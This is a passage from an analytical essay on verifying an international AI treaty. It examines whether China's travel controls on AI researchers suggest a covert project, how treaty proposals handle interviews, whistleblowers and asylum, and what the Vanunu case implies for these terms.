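| 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 6% |

If the project were smaller, the state might also be able to make each researcher less likely to disclose anything. It could choose the 20 most loyal researchers, pay them extremely well and watch each one closely, which would be hard to do with 200. But each of the 20 would probably know more about the whole project, so outsiders would learn more from any disclosure. Builders and suppliers could also still reveal a large project.

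AI agents that replaced the other 180 people would not go to conferences or complain to old friends, but they would leave records of their work, which a foreign agency might steal by hacking. Travel controls on human researchers would not affect that kind of theft.

### Whether travel controls suggest a covert AI project

Kuiken's remark about the companies that refused to meet his commission also applies to travel controls. The controls are evidence of something, but how strongly they suggest a covert AI project depends on how often states without such a project would impose them.

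Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. The inputs here are again invented. Before hearing of any controls, an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a covert AI project. The analyst also thinks that a state with such a project would restrict its researchers' travel 90 per cent of the time. If *q* is the chance that a state without a project would do the same, the revised probability is:

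P(project | controls) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + *q* × 0.9)

The answer is about 14 per cent if *q* is 60 per cent, and 50 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states, 100 have a covert project, and 90 of those restrict travel. If *q*, the share of states without a project that restrict travel, is 60 per cent, then 540 of the other 900 also restrict it. Only 90 of the 630 states with restrictions therefore have a project. If *q* is 10 per cent, only 90 states without a project restrict travel, so half of the states with restrictions have a project.

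For China, *q* should be high, because the country already restricted nuclear scientists and other people it considered strategic. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by InternetUA, China extended the restrictions to private AI companies because many of its best AI specialists built their careers at technology giants and private start-ups after ChatGPT appeared, so the people the state now considers strategic no longer work mainly for the state. Officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) adds that China and the United States had accused each other of stealing the capabilities of their AI models. A government with those worries might well restrict travel even if every AI project in the country were public.

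The details of the controls fit these ordinary motives too. A rule that covers founders, executives and some of their families is a natural response to the Manus sale. A state protecting a covert project would have at least as much reason to restrict the junior engineers who worked on it. Officials may be doing that without reporters knowing, but no known evidence suggests it.

If *q* is 60 per cent, China's controls raise the analyst's estimate only from 10 to 14 per cent. If *q* is 80 per cent, the estimate rises to 11 per cent, a negligible change. Someone who thinks the estimate should be nearer 50 per cent would have to argue that China would probably have let its AI researchers travel freely if it had no covert project, and China's treatment of other scientists makes that hard to believe.

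The absence of controls would have been better evidence. With the same invented inputs and *q* at 60 per cent, an analyst who saw a state let its researchers travel freely should lower the estimate from 10 per cent to just under 3. A state that wants to reassure its rivals could therefore benefit from not restricting its researchers.

The starting probability also depends heavily on what counts as a covert AI project. If the term included any classified military work that uses AI, the probability would be close to 100 per cent for both China and the United States, and travel controls could add almost nothing to it. The 10 per cent figure makes more sense for a large secret effort to build models more capable than those the public knows about.

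Missing names would be stronger evidence of a covert project than missed conferences, because a company has far fewer ordinary reasons to remove well-known researchers from its papers. In an illustrative case, a state with a covert project would do this half the time and a state without one only 5 per cent of the time, whether or not either restricts travel. An analyst who had put the chance of a covert project at 14 per cent because of travel controls should then raise it to about 63 per cent if the names disappeared. DeepSeek was still naming its authors in April 2026, which on the same assumptions lowers the 14 per cent to about 8, slightly below the analyst's estimate before considering travel controls.

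## Treaty terms that would give inspectors access to restricted researchers

A treaty could give inspectors the right to question people who might be working on a suspected covert AI project. Several published proposals for AI agreements include interviews and whistleblower protections. None of these terms mentions prior approval or exit bans by name, although one would forbid exit bans used as retaliation.

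Suppose Chen Yu, the hypothetical researcher in Hangzhou, has a husband and a six-year-old daughter. All three need official approval to travel, and her company holds her passport. China has joined a treaty that limits AI training, and she has discovered her company is training a model in a data centre it never declared to the inspectors.

### Interviews

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of checking compliance by how much cooperation they need. They put interviews with an AI company's key staff among the methods that require a state to grant access, and concede that these may need the permission of the state under suspicion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that interviews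 take place "in neutral locations with privacy and safety guarantees". They think states could arrange this in under a year, given the political will.

A neutral location would get Chen Yu away from any hidden microphones in Hangzhou. But she can't reach Geneva unless her company returns her passport, and the proposal doesn't require it to. If she does go, her husband and daughter will probably have to stay behind, and she will answer every question knowing she has to go home to them.

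MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, does not guarantee interviews with researchers. Article IX lists them among the mechanisms that a new international body "could" adopt. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, which "may be overseen by the researcher's home state to ensure no misconduct". The article does not mention a neutral location. In practice the overseer would be a minder, whereas Resolution 1441 let the inspectors in Iraq decide whether a minder could attend.

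In 2026, Scher kept the idea of home-state oversight and cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for interviewing staff. That precedent has the same weakness, because the convention lets inspectors interview staff only when representatives of the inspected state are present.

Chen Yu may never be interviewed, because Article IX does not settle who chooses the interviewees. If her company chooses, it can send colleagues who know only about the declared data centres, and they can answer every question truthfully.

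Under another mechanism in Article IX, which depends less on travel, the United States and China could place auditors inside the organisations where forbidden research is most likely. Scher compares them to the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Chen Yu could meet an American auditor in her own office without a passport, and the auditor might notice if she and five colleagues stopped coming to work. She would still need to speak to the auditor privately, which a strict foreign-contact rule would prevent. There would also be no auditor at a covert project housed in its own building.

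### Whistleblower channels

Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing as a method that a foreign state can use without the other side's permission, but they add that a determined state might "physically or digitally block" employees from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular in-person conversations as a remedy. Scher and Thiergart ask for channels that are "robust to intense state surveillance" but do not explain how to build them. Baker and colleagues give the most detailed design, in which employees regularly visit a building near their workplace that the inspectors have secured.

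This term would help Chen Yu more than the others. She could walk to the building without a passport and report the data centre on her first visit, if her company sent her. Baker and colleagues expect visits mainly from the most relevant employees, because some firms in the AI supply chain have around 100,000 staff. They argue that if a company sends impostors or leaves people out, someone in the group could report the deception. A colleague might mention that Chen Yu has been missing from the visits since March, but only if the colleague knows she should have been there.

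The contents of an anonymous report can also identify its author. If only eight people at a company know about an undeclared data centre, the authorities will have eight suspects as soon as inspectors ask about it. They can then stop approving trips for all eight and their families without working out who talked. Inspectors could lower this risk by finding separate evidence, such as satellite photographs, before they act on a report.

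Even a successful report might not lead to an inspection. The draft treaty would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after its Executive Council agreed by consensus. China would sit on that council, so it could block the inspection that Chen Yu had taken a risk to bring about. The United States could still act on her information in other ways, such as through sanctions.

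### Non-interference

Under Article X of the draft treaty, each party promises "not to interfere with the National Technical Means of verification" of the others, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede those means. The promise comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Whether this would protect contact with Chen Yu depends on the meaning of "national technical means". The commentary on the draft describes them as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. On that reading, a state could still refuse every researcher permission to travel, though it could not jam a satellite. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly and include whistleblowers. Under their definition, blocking an employee from reaching the inspectors would be a breach.

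Negotiators who wanted the broader meaning would have to write it into the treaty, because earlier arms-control agreements used the term for satellites and similar equipment. The United States might hesitate to agree, because the clause would also protect Chinese officials seeking information from engineers in California.

### Asylum and retaliation

The draft's asylum terms come closest to a right to leave. Governments would offer protection to whistleblowers and their families, "provide safe-conduct travel documents, and coordinate secure transit". This duty would apply to all parties, so China would arguably have to give Chen Yu these documents too. But to claim them, she would have to tell Chinese officials that she was a whistleblower while her whole family was still in Hangzhou. If another government issued the documents, Chinese border officers might not accept them.

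The commentary suggests using the 1951 Refugee Convention as a legal framework, perhaps with an amendment to make AI whistleblowing a recognised ground for asylum. That amendment would not help Chen Yu, because the convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country. The draft also cites two American laws as precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Both laws dealt with entry to the United States and could not make another government allow someone to leave.

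The draft's ban on retaliation is stronger. It protects whistleblowers and relatives at risk, and it lists "restriction of movement" among the forbidden measures. If officials responded to Chen Yu's report by barring her from leaving the country, China would be in breach, and the Executive Council could demand extra monitoring or call for sanctions. The ban would not lift restrictions that applied to her before she reported.

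Requiring prior approval for travel also makes later retaliation hard to prove. Suppose officials refuse a researcher's husband a trip to Thailand in March, she makes her report in May, and officials refuse him another trip in August. The second refusal may be a punishment, or they might have refused the trip anyway. If the family had been free to travel until May, the August refusal would look much more suspicious.

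Restrictions on a researcher's family can discourage disclosure even if the state never threatens anyone. A researcher with no partner or children who is allowed to attend a conference abroad could report the data centre while away and ask for asylum. Chen Yu would have to leave her daughter behind or get her husband and daughter out with her, and three applications for the same week would attract attention. She might accept the danger to herself but stay silent because her husband and daughter would share the consequences.

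### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear plant near Dimona, went abroad and in 1986 gave the Sunday Times in London details of the country's nuclear arsenal. Israeli agents abducted him in Italy on 30 September, days before the newspaper published its story. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served all 18 years of his sentence, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

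When Vanunu left prison in April 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving Israel or talking to foreigners. According to Amnesty International UK, these orders were to expire after one year, but the authorities renewed them. He also could not enter an embassy or go within 500 metres of a border, port or airport (Amnesty International, 2014). Index on Censorship's *Mordechai Vanunu jailed again in Israel* (2010) reports that he returned to prison in May 2010 for "unauthorised meetings with foreigners", including his Norwegian girlfriend.

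+972 Magazine's *Israel renews restrictions on nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu* reports that, according to his lawyer, many countries had offered to take Vanunu. He also had an adopted family in the United States. But he could not go abroad while Israel barred him from leaving, and the rule about embassies stopped him from seeking a foreign government's shelter inside Israel.

Judicial review did not help Vanunu either. In 2013 Israel's High Court agreed that his restrictions needed rigorous periodic review but found that the state had justified them, according to Bob's *High Court*. The court refused him again in December 2019, 33 years after his disclosure. The judges had seen material from the state and concluded that he still held dangerous secrets and wanted to reveal them, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*. The Soviet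 Union, by comparison, usually let German nuclear scientists leave after a cooling-off period of about two years.

The court's reasoning exposes a weakness in the draft treaty's ban on retaliation. Israel could say it restricted Vanunu to protect secrets he had not yet told, not to punish him for those he had. The Washington Times (2004) quoted a former intelligence colonel, Ilan Lerman, who gave another motive, the need to "deter any further whistleblowing". A treaty body would have to decide which motive mattered, using evidence that the state controlled. Similarly, Chen Yu knows many things about her company that are unrelated to the undeclared data centre, and China could cite any of them as a reason to keep her at home.

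Unlike Chen Yu, Vanunu was not reporting a treaty breach, because Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he went to a newspaper instead of an inspector. A state that had signed an AI treaty would have promised not to punish people like Chen Yu, and would face some diplomatic consequences for breaking that promise. Vanunu's case also warns against relying on travel alone, since he was abroad when Israel caught him. But Israel had let him leave the country. If it had kept his passport when he left Dimona, he might never have met the Sunday Times in London.

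### Terms that could be added

Four additions would address travel controls more directly. The published proposals at least partly support two of them, and the other two are the author's inferences.

| Added term | Origin | How a state could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A declared list of relevant staff | Implied by Baker and colleagues, who suggest ways to catch false claims about who the relevant staff are | Leave out everyone on the covert project |
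| Random selection of interviewees | Baker and colleagues mention it, mainly for investigating suspicions | Rehearse everyone on the list |
| Notice of each new travel restriction | Author's inference | Restrict people informally |
| Guaranteed exit for interviewees and their families | Author's inference, extending the draft's terms for whistleblowers | Put pressure on relatives who stay behind |

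Random selection works well only if the staff list is complete. In an invented example, a company declares 500 staff, 25 of whom know about an undeclared data centre, and inspectors draw 40 names every three months. They have about an 88 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 25. If one in ten of those who know would reveal something when questioned, each round has about an 18 per cent chance of exposing the data centre, and four independent rounds have a 55 per cent chance. If the company leaves all 25 people off the list, the chance is zero whatever the other numbers are.

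A random draw would also protect Chen Yu, since nobody could ask why the inspectors had picked her.

The state would have to give notice whenever an authority or employer took a listed person's passport, refused them a trip or imposed an exit ban. It would have to report the measure and the reason within, say, five days, the time the draft allows a government to answer another's concerns. An application still unanswered after two weeks would count as a refusal. Inspectors would then have a record of what was normal before a disclosure, including whether officials refused 5 per cent of trips or 80 per cent, though the notices would not free anyone. The state could fairly object that foreign agencies would learn from the notices which researchers it valued most. Inspectors might have to settle for totals without names, which would still give them the refusal rate but would not help them prove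 retaliation against a particular family.

Guaranteed exit would let everyone the inspectors selected travel to the interview with a spouse and children. It would have to apply to all interviewees so that no one's trip stood out, which is also why Baker and colleagues want every visit to last equally long. If 40 families each spent four days in Geneva, Chen Yu's trip would look like the other 39, and she could ask for asylum before the flight home, though her parents would still be in China. The arrangement would be cheap compared with monitoring a data centre, but China would probably resist it more than any other addition, because any of the 40 researchers could decide to stay abroad.

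### Objections to guaranteed access

States would worry about espionage first. An interviewer who asks how a company organised a training run may learn a trade secret, and an intelligence officer who meets 40 engineers every three months will notice which of them are unhappy. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to agreed questions and ban any transfer of models, data or code outside a secure system. The parties would also agree on what inspectors may tell or ask employees, so that employees could tell their company if an inspector went too far.

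That last safeguard could harm the people it is meant to protect, because a company that may ask Chen Yu what the inspector wanted to know can also ask what she answered. A fixed list of questions also makes it easier to rehearse answers. But narrow questions can still be useful, and inspectors in Iraq learned little from vague ones. A truthful answer to "Have you used any computers that are missing from this declaration?" would expose the data centre without revealing a training method.

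Poaching is a more awkward problem, because a rival could use asylum to recruit leading researchers. An American company could encourage an engineer to report a trivial breach and then hire her. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. A treaty could apply the same test to permanent asylum, or have whistleblowers resettled in countries without a large AI industry, though the proposals include neither condition. Under the first condition, Chen Yu would have to decide without knowing whether her family could stay abroad. Rivals would have less incentive to poach under MIRI's draft than they do today, since the treaty would forbid much of the research they would want recruits to do.

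A foreign interviewer might also coerce a witness, for instance by hinting at visa trouble for a brother in California. Home-state oversight is supposed to prevent this, but it would put a minder back in the interview. One compromise, not in the proposals, would be to record each interview and have a neutral body keep the recording sealed unless the researcher complained. The home state must not get a copy, or the researcher would be as inhibited as with a minder present.

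The United States would also object. Under the draft, Chinese officials would interview American researchers, and a guarantee of exit would override the rule that people with security clearances need approval for private trips.

A treaty might even give governments a new excuse for travel controls. The draft requires each state to prevent forbidden research and forbids it to assist such research elsewhere, so China could say it was keeping Chen Yu at home in case she joined a banned project abroad. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification mechanisms for political repression. To prevent this, the treaty would have to prohibit travel restrictions imposed without evidence against the individual. This is also an inference, not a published term.

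### Checking chips instead of people

A state that refused inspectors access to its researchers could offer inspections of its chips and data centres instead. That might be a fair exchange if the treaty limited only the size of training runs. The draft treaty would have inspectors, cameras and power meters monitor every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, and this would work whether or not Chen Yu could travel abroad. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the more advanced monitoring tools to need years of development, and Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring could require millions of sensors. Until those tools are ready, inspectors would need more physical access to data centres.

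Chip checks are much less useful for enforcing a ban on research. By Barnett's figures, a team could do much of that research on a cluster half the size of the smallest one the draft would monitor. Inspectors also cannot meter a data centre they have not found. Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to detect covert projects, while automated checks would suit declared organisations better. Chen Yu's information concerns an undeclared site, where inspectors would most need a human source.

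Baker and colleagues mention one possible substitute for researchers like her. If AI systems take over much of the engineering, a treaty could require developers to train them to refuse to help with violations and to report any they see. The systems would not need to travel or seek asylum to do this. A company could undo the training, but the people who did so would know about the violation, and any of them might report it.
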